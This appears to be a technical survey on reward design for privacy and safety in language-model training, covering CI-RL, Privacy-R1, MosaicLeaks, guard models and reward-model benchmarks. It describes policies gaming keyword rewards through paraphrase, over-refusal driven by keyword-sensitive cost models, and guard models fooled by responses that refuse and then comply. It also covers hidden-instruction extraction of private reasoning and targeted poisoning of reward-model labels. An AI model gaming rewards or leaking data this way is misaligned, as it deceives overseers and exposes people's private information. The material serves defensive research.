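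All these scores use the same kind of keyword as the reward, so a policy that had only learned to avoid keywords would also score well. *PrivacyLens* is a better test because its cases are longer and messier than the training data, and the judge (GPT-4o in this experiment) counts a leak if the message reveals the information in any wording. The table gives three figures for each model: as released, with the prompt that asks for reasoning about each item, and after CI-RL. The leakage and helpfulness figures come from Microsoft's blog post about the work, *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*.

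| Model | Leakage rate | Adjusted leakage rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 28.8%, 31.1% | 52.1%, 46.6%, 29.6% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3%, 44.8%, 33.7% | 52.4%, 45.7%, 33.9% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 21.3%, 18.5% | 38.9%, 31.5%, 29.4% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9%, 42.8%, 33.9% | 51.2%, 44.4%, 34.4% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

Training improved the two Qwen models well beyond what the prompt achieved. The prompt alone cut Mistral's leakage sharply by making its answers much less useful, and CI-RL restored the usefulness at nearly the same leakage rate. Llama's leakage rate didn't improve. It started low because Llama's answers were so unhelpful. Leakage did fall among its helpful answers, mostly because of the prompt.

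It is less clear whether developers need the training. Microsoft also describes PrivacyChecker, a longer prompt that makes a model list every flow of information in a planned message and allow or withhold each one. It cut leakage on *PrivacyLens* from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1, without retraining. In a live version of the test, where OpenAI's o3 used real email and note-taking tools, leakage fell less, from 28.6% to 16.7% with three tools. These models are much larger than the ones Lan and colleagues trained, so the figures don't show which method works better. Lan and colleagues also didn't compare CI-RL with fine-tuning on examples of good messages, which would be easier.

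### Choosing what a remote model may see

In CI-RL, a perfect message always exists, but some requests have no such answer because a good reply depends on the private details. A person might run a small model on their own computer for privacy but want the better answers of a large commercial one. In *Privacy-R1*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a system that uses both models for a single request. A program splits the request into sentences, and a small network called a router sends each sentence to the local model or the remote one. The local model then combines the results into a final answer. Training updates only the router, which is therefore the policy, and leaves both language models unchanged.

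The reward for a request is

$$R = G - \lambda L^2$$

where $G$ is 1 if a language model judges the final answer at least as good as a reference answer written with the full request in view, and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the share of the request's personal identifiers that reach the remote model, and $\lambda$ is normally 5. If a patient's question contains five identifiers, sending one of them costs 0.2, sending two costs 0.8 and sending three costs 1.8. The router therefore gains by disclosing up to two of the five if that turns a poor answer into a good one.

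Dividing by the number of identifiers distorts this reward even more than it distorts CI-RL's. The penalty for sending a name is 5 if it is the only identifier in the request and 0.05 if there are nine others.

Before the reinforcement learning, Hui and colleagues taught the router a cautious rule: keep every sentence that contains an identifier on the local model. They tested the system on 204 medical questions, taken from anonymised conversations between patients and doctors into which GPT-5 had inserted invented names, dates, clinics and record numbers. With Qwen2-7B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, the results were:

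| Method | Answers at least as good as the reference | Identifiers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 60.1% | 0% |
| Remote model, identifiers removed | 72.3% | 0% |
| Router trained on the cautious rule | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| PAPILLON, which rewrites the whole request | 76.2% | 18.5% |
| Privacy-R1, $\lambda=5$ | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| Privacy-R1, $\lambda=20$ | 79.2% | 1.2% |
| Remote model, full request | 91.5% | 100% |

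At the normal setting, training with a privacy penalty made the router leak four times as much as before, but it also raised the share of good answers by 17 percentage points. This happens because the policy leaks whenever a better answer adds more to the reward than the penalty takes away. The result at a setting of 20 is more impressive, because it beats the cautious rule on both quality and leakage.

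$\lambda$ had a steady effect, unlike the weights in CI-RL. Hui and colleagues tried five settings from 1 to 20. Each increase reduced leakage, which fell from 15.5% to 1.2% overall, while quality fell from 90.1% to 79.2%. The best choice changes with $\lambda$ when some answers depend on the identifiers.

Hui and colleagues chose a squared penalty to discourage large leaks. With a linear penalty, $\lambda L$, more than 80% of a request's identifiers reached the remote model in 16.2% of requests. The squared penalty reduced this to 1.1%, at almost the same quality.

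With the same $\lambda$, the squared penalty is never harsher than the linear one, because $L^2$ is no bigger than $L$ for any share between 0 and 1, and both subtract $\lambda$ for a complete leak. Harsher treatment of large leaks therefore can't explain the result, which would be easier to understand if the linear version had used a smaller $\lambda$. The squared form has an advantage when two routers leak the same amount on average. With $\lambda=5$, a router that exposes everything in one request out of ten receives an average penalty of 0.5, while one that exposes a tenth of every request receives 0.05. The linear penalty is the same for both.

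The router forwards sentences word for word, so it can't evade the check by paraphrasing. The formula ignores the purpose of a disclosure, so it treats a patient's age sent to a medical service and her record number sent to an advertiser as equal leaks if both are on the list. Hui and colleagues warn against using the system where a user needs a guarantee that nothing private gets out.

### Searches that leak only in combination

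In *MosaicLeaks*, a language model acting as an observer pieces together a company's secrets from an agent's web searches. Gurung and colleagues also trained an agent to avoid such leaks while working through chains of linked questions, some answered from the company's private files and some from the web.

One run can involve more than 30 calls to the model. A single reward at the end gave unstable training, probably because it spread credit over calls that had nothing to do with the result. Gurung and colleagues therefore rewarded each step according to the situation the agent was in. When it plans a search, the rewards are:

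| What the planned search does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the document that holds the answer | 1.25 |
| Stops, because the agent already has the document | 1.00 |
| Looks in the right place (files or web) without finding it | 0.25 |
| Anything else | 0 |
| Produces unusable output | −1 |

When the agent chooses what to read, it earns a reward of 1 for picking the right document and 0 for picking another. The researchers drop the step from training if the right document wasn't among the options. They compare each call only with other calls made on the same question in the same situation, so a good search doesn't lose credit because a later step failed.

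The privacy part of the reward applies to planned searches. Running a large model as the observer at every step would take too much compute, so Gurung and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate one. Given a set of searches and a list of private facts, it estimates the probability $P$ that the searches reveal a fact. For a new batch of searches $w$, with $W$ standing for that batch together with the recent ones before it, the costs are

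$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max\big(0,\; P(w) - 0.5\big)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\big(0,\; P(W) - \max(P(W \setminus w),\, 0.5)\big)$$

and the training subtracts the larger of the two. Suppose the earlier searches score 0.4, the new batch scores 0.3 on its own, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and it falls on the batch that completed the picture. The direct cost covers a different case. If the earlier searches have already given the secret away, repeating it adds nothing to the total and the mosaic cost is zero, so without the direct cost the agent could go on repeating it for free.

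The largest possible penalty is 0.5. A search that certainly leaks but finds the document still earns 0.75, three times as much as a safe search that looks in the right place and finds nothing. A safe search that finds the document earns the full 1.25, however, and Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent could solve them without leaking. On the test chains, which concern a company absent from the training data, Qwen3-4B learned to do that:

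| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains answered correctly | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Task reward only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Task and privacy rewards | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Both rewards and a privacy instruction | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Both rewards, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The task reward made leaks much more common, partly because the agent learned to search more. Adding the privacy reward lowered accuracy by about one point and removed seven-eighths of the leaks. With a privacy instruction but no training, the agent leaked in 25.5% of runs, and the instruction seemed to work mainly by making it search the web less. The trained agent made more web searches than the original model (5.1 per chain compared with 3.8), but a smaller share of them named the company (16.8% compared with 42.9%) or included a percentage (5.3% compared with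 17.3%).

Both penalties helped reduce leaks. With the direct penalty alone, 15.1% of runs leaked, compared with 14.5% when only what a batch added in combination with others was penalised. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

The classifier behind the penalty is mediocre. It catches 76% of leaks, and about three in eight of its alarms are false. The results also depend heavily on one model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, which wrote the private facts, labelled the classifier's training data and did the main evaluation. When Gurung and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 100 of the chains instead, it found leaks in 52.0% of runs before training and 14.3% after, compared with StepFun's 38.3% and 7.3%. Leaks therefore still fell when the judge had played no part in the training, though by a smaller proportion. The reward doesn't penalise revealing the research topic, which an observer could still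 guess in 24.2% of runs. The topic would itself be private if, for example, a patient's agent were looking up a particular disease.

### Paraphrase and keyword matching

A keyword reward misses reworded disclosures, like the one about Sophia's loan. The student's email could likewise say that a close relative has been ill and avoid the restricted keyword "uncle". The policy also loses credit when it rewords useful information. In another of Lan and colleagues' examples, a professor shares teaching strategies with a colleague, and one of the required keywords is "peer-discussion". An email that recommends having students talk in pairs conveys the same idea but gets no credit for it. The reward therefore encourages the policy to copy the required items and to rephrase any restricted ones it mentions.

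The *PrivacyLens* results suggest that CI-RL models didn't rely heavily on this loophole, since leakage fell in three of the four models under a judge that can recognise a paraphrase. Stronger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit it more often. In his dissertation, Lan calls the keyword reward "simple and auditable but coarse". He suggests replacing it with a reward model trained on contextual integrity, or with a language model that judges messages against a written rubric.

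*Need to Know* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a user's request before a remote model sees it. Its privacy reward measures how many words the rewrite shares with a sensitive passage instead of relying on exact matches alone. The rewrite earns credit for keeping essential content only if the privacy check finds no leak. The reward also shrinks when the rewrite exceeds a target length, because the model could otherwise pad the text to cover more of the essential content. Word overlap would catch "my uncle is unwell" as a version of "my uncle's health" but would probably miss "a close relative has been ill".

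### Private data in the reasoning

The CI-RL program reads only the finished message. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a user wants to tell her family about her friend Charlie's new job. Before training, the email from Qwen2.5-7B mentions that Charlie was unhappy with the long hours at the old job. After training, the email leaves this out, but the reasoning that precedes it still includes Charlie's salary, $120,000 a year, and then concludes that sharing it would be intrusive. Mentioning the salary in the reasoning does not change the reward.

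This does harm only if someone sees the reasoning, which some products display and others store in logs. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) found that reasoning models frequently write users' sensitive data into their reasoning. An attacker can extract the data with instructions hidden in text that the model reads, or the model can include it in the answer by accident. The paper also found that more reasoning made models' answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning. CI-RL encourages this kind of reasoning because its prompt asks for a comment on every item in the file.

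A developer could also run the keyword check on the reasoning. The model would then have to refer to an item by its label ("compensation: not needed") without repeating its value, which would be possible with the neutral labels in Lan and colleagues' data. The *MosaicLeaks* penalty doesn't cover the reasoning either, because it applies only to searches sent outside the company.

### Norms written by a language model

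GPT-4 decided which items the CI-RL messages should contain, and some of its decisions are debatable. It restricted the student's C−, although a tutor might find the grade useful and many students would mention it. A policy trained on this example learns to withhold the grade whether or not students agree with that decision. Lan and colleagues say that human annotation would be better but is scarce and expensive. Training on GPT-4's norms also reduced leakage on *PrivacyLens*, which is somewhat reassuring because people checked that benchmark's norms.

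The other two projects had people check the data for different things. Three annotators reviewed 240 of the medical questions in *Privacy-R1* and judged nearly all of them coherent and consistent. Two of the *MosaicLeaks* researchers checked that the documents supported the answers in every chain of questions. Neither group judged whether the items on the private list should be private.

Lan proposes letting organisations and users supply their own lists, which is easy with a keyword rule because the program stays the same. A hospital could add its own restricted items and retrain, or put its policy in the prompt. This helps when the person who supplies the list is the one entitled to decide, but it doesn't help the student whose details are in the professor's email, because the student has no say in the professor's settings.

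### Memorised data and leaks that build up

All three rewards take their list of what is private from the files or request given to the model, so they don't cover personal data that the model memorised from its training text. If a CI-RL model added a real stranger's phone number to the email to the tutoring centre, the program would find no restricted keyword and the reward would stay the same.

The rewards also treat each task separately, while a person's assistant may use the same stored information for months. A study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) measured how violations accumulate. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different items on different runs. Telling the models to protect privacy made them share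 either everything or nothing.

The mosaic cost could in principle cover a longer history by comparing each new message with everything the assistant has already told the same recipient. The scorer would then need a record of every disclosure and its recipient, which would itself be a detailed file on the user.

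## Who or what judges a response unsafe

Lan and colleagues could use a simple program as the judge in CI-RL because GPT-4 had already listed what each message should include and leave out. Most conversations come without such a list, so developers need another way to judge responses. They can ask people to label the responses, have a language model check them against written rules, use a guard model, or use a newer kind of reward model that reads the developer's safety guidelines along with the response. Developers who choose an automatic judge usually still need human labels to train it or to test it against.

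### Human labels

Two public datasets from Peking University supplied training data for several of the automatic judges described below. Ji, Liu and colleagues built the first, *BeaverTails* (2023), from the opening questions of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, generated several answers to each question, and more than 70 crowdworkers judged them.

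The crowdworkers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, self-harm and privacy violation. An answer counted as safe only if it raised no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to the same question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Safe answers always ranked above unsafe ones for harmlessness. Because the crowdworkers judged the question and answer together, a good reply could count as safe even if the question was appalling. Instructions for a crime would count as unsafe, however politely they were worded.

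The larger release of BeaverTails has about 100,000 different question-and-answer pairs, each labelled by an average of three or four crowdworkers. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was more harmless, where guessing would produce 50% agreement. The low agreement on rankings is a problem for reward models and cost models, which learn largely from them.

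The second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), by Ji, Hong and colleagues, has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 19 categories, again including privacy violation. Language models wrote 78% of the questions. GPT-4 suggested labels with an explanation, and 28 annotators decided. Pairwise agreement among GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality inspectors, managers and researchers ranged from 82% to 88%. Some of that agreement may come from annotators accepting GPT-4's suggestions.

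Ji, Hong and colleagues also added three levels of severity:

| Severity | General meaning | Privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight, lawful harm that people can deal with themselves | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable harm that needs professionals or the authorities | Disclosing health or financial records without permission |
| Severe | Widespread harm that needs a national or international response | A breach that exposes millions of people's records |

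The scale depends heavily on how many people are affected. If an assistant tells a woman's employer that she has epilepsy and she loses her job, the harm counts as moderate at most. An assistant that writes one message at a time could rarely commit a severe privacy violation, so a penalty based on these levels would almost always be one of two sizes.

### What a "safe" label says about privacy

*PKU-SafeRLHF* defines privacy violation as unauthorised access to private information, its disclosure or misuse, and illegal tracking or surveillance. Whether a disclosure is unauthorised often depends on facts that the annotator doesn't have. Suppose a tenant asks for her housing officer's phone number and the model gives one. The annotator can't tell from the conversation whether the number is real, whether the council published it or whether the tenant has any business with the officer. The guidelines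 tell annotators to withdraw questions that are hard to understand without more context, but here the annotator understands the question and lacks the information needed to judge the answer.

Disclosure from stored files is even harder to judge. The questions in BeaverTails average fewer than 14 words, too short to include a patient's file. An annotator who saw only a finished message to a clinic wouldn't know whether the patient had asked the assistant to mention her bank balance. A "safe" label therefore means that nothing in the question or answer looked like a violation, but the information may still have been inappropriate for its recipient.

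The privacy labels in *PKU-SafeRLHF* also seem to cover a lot of ordinary crime, and they overlap noticeably with the cybercrime labels. In one published example, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the model explains how to do it through an intermediary. The labels include privacy violation, although the answer discloses nobody's personal data. The guidelines also let annotators omit a category if another is much more serious, so an answer about violence that leaks an address might not be labelled a privacy violation. A cost model trained on these labels should learn to penalise advice on hacking or stalking, but there is much less reason to expect it to penalise one unnecessary personal detail in an otherwise proper email.

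### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help a user in another country. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried to reduce such problems by giving detailed instructions to a language model instead. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since launching GPT-4.

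The method first sorts requests by the kind of response they should get. A request for criminal advice, such as how to break into a landlord's email, calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a soft refusal, which also acknowledges the user's distress. The model should comply with harmless requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text that somebody else wrote.

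A language model called the grader then checks a series of true-or-false propositions about the response. These include whether it contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. For the landlord's email, a short and polite refusal is ideal, a refusal with a lecture is less good, and an answer with instructions is unacceptable. The grader gives the probability that each proposition is true, and these probabilities become features $\phi_i$ in the reward:

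$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers generated four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised this loss over pairs in which the rules rank response $a$ above response $b$:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

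Suppose the helpfulness model gives the hacking instructions a score of 2 and the polite refusal 0.5. Before the rules are applied, the loss is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. It reaches zero once the rules have raised the refusal's score by 2.5 points relative to the instructions' score, and increasing the weights further doesn't reduce the loss on this pair. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

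People labelled just 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. The largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly, the next largest 75% and the smallest 44%, which is worse than chance. Training with smaller graders generally led to more refusals of harmless requests.

Members of the research team then compared three models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
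|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives equal weight to unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels. The rule-trained model scored only 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only model, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each score. The difference between them was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where the guard model Llama Guard 2 classified 95.2% of the rule-trained model's responses as safe, compared with 85.7% for the helpfulness-only model and 98.8% for the model trained on human labels.

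The human-labelled data contained too few refusals with low ratings, so the first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues repaired the data before making the comparison, but their result is still better evidence about this one dataset than about human labelling in general.

The experiment's guidelines covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, but not privacy. A developer could easily add the proposition "the message tells the recipient something the task doesn't require", but the grader would need the user's file and the recipient's identity to check it, and that judgement is harder than recognising an apology. OpenAI acknowledges that the method works best when the rules are clear, and warns that a grader could amplify its own biases.

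### Weighting rules by how varied their scores are

With many rules, a developer has to decide how much each should count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a method that needs no training to find the weights. They chose ten safety rules from a pool of 100 with GPT-4's help and had Llama 3 70B rate the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs under each rule. The pairs came from Anthropic's HH data and *PKU-SafeRLHF*. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings:

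$$H = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of answers that received rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred. The correlation was −0.84 on the HH data and −0.96 on *PKU-SafeRLHF*. The researchers therefore give each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/\tau}$, with $\tau$ normally set to 2.

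Suppose a privacy rule gives 95% of answers the top rating and 5% the bottom one, and a tone rule splits answers evenly between the two. The privacy rule has lower entropy (0.20 against 0.69), so it gets about 28% more weight. This suits privacy because most conversations raise no privacy issue, but the few that do should count.

Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are, not whether they are right, so a rule that splits answers evenly could still be correct every time. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives almost no weight to a rule that fails to rate better answers higher, but their proof applies to any such rule, whatever its entropy. The case for the method therefore rests on correlations measured across only ten rules. Accuracy in those correlations means agreement with human preferences, so a privacy rule that caught leaks the annotators had missed would look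 inaccurate.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model that used these weights did better than versions with equal or random weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, it also beat several larger reward models.

### Guard models and the Configurable Safety Reward Model

A guard model can judge a response in one step, without a separate check for each rule. Ji, Hong and colleagues compared several on their own data in 2024. Llama Guard detected 59% of the unsafe question-and-answer pairs, Llama Guard 2 detected 87%, and a guard trained on *PKU-SafeRLHF* detected 94%, helped by having been trained on that kind of label. Perspective API, which measures toxicity rather than harm in general, detected 11%.

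A guard that works well as a filter may make a poor reward. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) point out in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that classifiers tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose four responses about the landlord's email range from a vague hint to complete instructions, and a guard gives each a 99% chance of being unsafe. If that score were the only reward, GRPO would learn nothing from the group. Guards that reason about written guidelines before answering tend to have the opposite fault, with scores that are too flat, and they take longer.

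The researchers' alternative, the Configurable Safety Reward Model, takes the conversation, the response and a set of written guidelines, and returns a safety label and a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on real conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and used language models to vary only the guidelines. A language model might, for example, add a category prohibiting a response that the existing guidelines allowed. The same response could then be labelled safe in one training example and unsafe in another, so the reward model had to use the guidelines to label both correctly.

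To get graded scores, the researchers also wrote stricter and looser versions of the same guideline. A strict guideline on violence might prohibit all injuries, while a looser one prohibits only the most gruesome. They kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the stricter guideline caught more than 95% of what the looser one caught. Training then separated the scores that one response received under the two versions. When they checked 100 pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order of strictness.

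The model reached an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, which test judgments of responses under guidelines that change from case to case. F1 in these tests normally combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, so the figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's 97.1. If both shares were equal on DynaBench, the model would miss about a quarter of violations, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false. The researchers also report that language models trained with its scores balanced safety and helpfulness better than those trained with existing alternatives.

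For privacy, the attraction is that a guideline could say that a clinic may receive a referral but not a bank balance. It would also be easier to change. If a hospital decided that its assistant should stop mentioning appointment times in emails, the work would depend on the judge:

| Judge | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human labels | Write new instructions, collect labels and retrain the reward model |
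| Rules with a grader | Add a proposition, check the grader's accuracy and refit the weights |
| Guard model with fixed categories | Retrain the guard |
| Reward model that reads guidelines | Edit the guidelines |

In every case, the developer would still have to train the assistant again for the new reward to change its behaviour.

### Harmless answers with alarming words

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Dai and colleagues' cost model for *Safe RLHF* reacted strongly to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Any score above zero means harmful, and the cost model gave this response 0.80. It gave 0.70 to another response, which refused to help steal government data because such methods were "dangerous and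 unethical".

A policy trained against these scores would lose reward for explaining why it refused. It could score higher by refusing without giving a reason or by avoiding whole subjects, which would make it less useful. The researchers say that a harmful answer can also go unpenalised if it lacks the usual keywords.

The researchers blame part of the problem on how the cost model is trained. It has to rank responses by harmfulness and also give safe ones scores below zero. Five responses to one question produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels. If all five are safe, the comparisons still push the least safe one's score up, and in an example the researchers constructed, it ends up above zero.

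This can happen, but it isn't clear how often. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained a cost model in much the same way and asked people to grade the safety of answers. On average, a cost of zero fell where people drew the line between safe and unsafe. A cost model that is right on average can still misjudge the novelist's question.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the rankings with safe-or-unsafe labels and fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama 2 7B as a classifier. The classifier scored the lock answer 0.05 and the refusal 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time on test cases the researchers had put together. However, under their labels, any information that could assist wrongdoing is unsafe, whatever the user intends. That would be a bad rule for personal data, because almost any address could help a stalker, including one a delivery driver needs.

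### Harmful answers with a refusal in them

Guard models can also label a harmful response safe because it contains the wording of a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced this error to training data. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset for guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Training on such data rarely penalises a guard for ignoring what comes after the refusal.

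One study added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses, leaving everything else unchanged, and tested three such sentences on nine guard models. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, caught 67% of the original harmful responses but missed more than half of these when a refusal was added at the beginning. Adding unrelated sentences instead had almost no effect. Smaller guards were generally easier to fool than larger ones from the same family.

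A reward that included this error would favour responses that refuse and then comply. For example, an assistant might write that it can't reveal where a tenant's former partner lives, then mention that he has moved into the flat above the bakery on Mill Street. Feng and colleagues tested guards only as classifiers, so they don't show that training produces this behaviour. But a policy that sometimes wrote such answers by chance would get a higher reward for them than for plain disclosures. Rule-based rewards offer some protection because the grader checks separately whether a response refuses and whether it complies, but this fails if the grader makes the same mistake.

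The researchers corrected the error without retraining the guards. They found a few components inside each guard that responded to refusal wording, and suppressed those components. Across seven guards, the average share of harmful responses that an opening refusal could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals as before.

Better training data may prevent the problem. Two guards trained on Aegis2 data were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences. The dataset includes 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing, so refusal wording is a less reliable clue to the label.

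### Looking inside reward models

Researchers found the errors described so far by comparing scores with the text. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of a reward model's scores in its internal activity. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF* and WildGuardMix. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity at one layer with a small number of active features, here at most 64 at once out of 16,384.

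For each feature, the researchers added up its activity over all the preferred answers ($h^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-$), and calculated

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ across features and prevents rarely active ones from getting extreme scores. A positive $s$ means that the feature is more active in preferred answers. GPT-4o described the features with the largest scores and rated their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

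GPT-4o's descriptions of the features need some caution. It described the highest-ranked feature as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature's score was +0.59, meaning it was more active in the answers people preferred. This may be because good refusals often name the harm they are refusing to help with. If so, the feature detects the topic of harm rather than harmful advice. The same confusion affected the *Safe RLHF* cost model.

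The features were more useful for finding bad training data. Shi and colleagues used them to score every preference pair and removed the 4% whose preferred answer looked least safe relative to the rejected one. After retraining, the smaller model's safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.3% to 94.2% and the larger model's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing 4% at random changed the scores by less than a point. Using the features to remove 10% of pairs helped less, probably because it also discarded useful borderline cases.

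When the researchers reversed the labels of the 0.5% of pairs that most strongly favoured safety, about 500 pairs, the safety scores fell to 83.1% and 86.9%. Reversing ten times as many labels at random lowered safety scores by no more than a point. The targeted reversal hardly changed general chat scores, so a developer who monitored only those wouldn't notice the drop in safety.

Random disagreement among annotators is less worrying than mistakes that all go the same way. If annotators regularly overlook an unnecessary detail about a third person, the reward model will learn to overlook it too. Removing suspicious pairs helps only when the model already has a feature that detects the problem, and a model trained on data with few leaks from stored files may not have one.

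### How reward models do on safety benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark tests whether a model scores better responses to a prompt higher than worse ones. The safety part of the original RewardBench has become fairly easy. Shi and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model already scored 92%, and *ARES* (2026), which retrains reward models on failures found by automated attacks, reports an average of 97.6%. The score on one difficult group of harmful questions rose from 78.7% to 94.8%.

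RM-Bench tests for both kinds of mistake. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its safety part has 284 harmful prompts that call for a refusal and 157 that sound alarming but deserve an answer, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The second group matters because a reward model that always preferred refusals would score perfectly on the first.

A reward model that scores well on fixed examples may still judge unreliably. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on examples changed in ways that could occur in real use. Nearly all the models showed serious weaknesses on the safety parts of RM-Bench and the newer RewardBench 2, with far more on RewardBench 2. Mire and colleagues also found that reward models become less accurate when the text is in African American English.

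None of these benchmarks has a separate category for privacy. The closest is *RewardBench 2* (2025), whose safety part includes requests for personal data, such as a famous person's home address, with made-up details in the bad answers. These prompts can show whether a reward model scores a refusal above an answer that gives an address. They don't show whether it can distinguish a proper disclosure from an improper one, because a stranger has no claim to the address. *PrivacyLens* tests disclosure from files, but it tests the language model that writes the message, not the reward model used to train it. A direct test of the reward model would supply the patient's file, name the clinic as the recipient and offer two messages that differ only in whether they mention her bank balance. Repeating the test with a mortgage lender as the recipient would identify a reward model that penalises any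 mention of a bank balance, whoever receives it.

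## Combining helpfulness with safety: weighted sums, constraints and gates

A developer who scores helpfulness and harm separately has to decide how much reward a useful but harmful answer should earn. A weighted sum multiplies the harm score by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. A constraint sets a limit on harm, and training maximises helpfulness within that limit. A gate rewards helpfulness only in answers that pass a safety check.

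### The same three messages under each rule

Suppose the clinic is slow to book patients who might not pay. The assistant can send the careful message, with only the three items the clinic needs. It can add the patient's bank balance, which would get her an earlier appointment but which she doesn't want the receptionist to see. Or it can refuse to write. Each message has a helpfulness score $R$ and a cost $C$, and a cost above zero means that the message is harmful:

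| Message | Helpfulness $R$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −1 |
| With the bank balance | 5 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 |

The refusal has the lowest cost because it discloses nothing at all. A weighted sum gives each message a reward of $R - \nu C$, where $\nu$ is the weight on harm:

| Message | $\nu = 0.5$ | $\nu = 1$ | $\nu = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| With the bank balance | 4 | 3 | 1 |
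| Refusal | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

The careful message comes first only if the weight is between 2/3 and 1.5. With a lower weight, leaking pays. With a higher one, the extra safety of a refusal is worth more than the appointment. If the bank balance raised the message's helpfulness to 10, no weight would put the careful message first, because it would take a weight above 2.33 to beat the leak and one below 1.5 to beat the refusal. (CI-RL's weights never caused this problem, because its formula gave no credit for leaking or for refusing.)

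A constraint that every message must have a cost of at most zero rules out the leak, however helpful it is, so the careful message wins with 3 points against 0. But most training methods limit the average cost instead, which allows some leaks. A policy that sends the careful message two-thirds of the time and the bank balance one-third of the time has an average cost of exactly zero. Its average helpfulness is 3.67, so it scores higher than a policy that always sends the careful message.

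Under a simple gate, the careful message gets a reward of 3, while the refusal and the leak both get 0, even if the leak's helpfulness rises to 10. A policy that hasn't yet learned to write the careful message gets no more reward for refusing than for leaking, so developers often make the reward for leaking negative.

### Separate labels and a cost with a zero point

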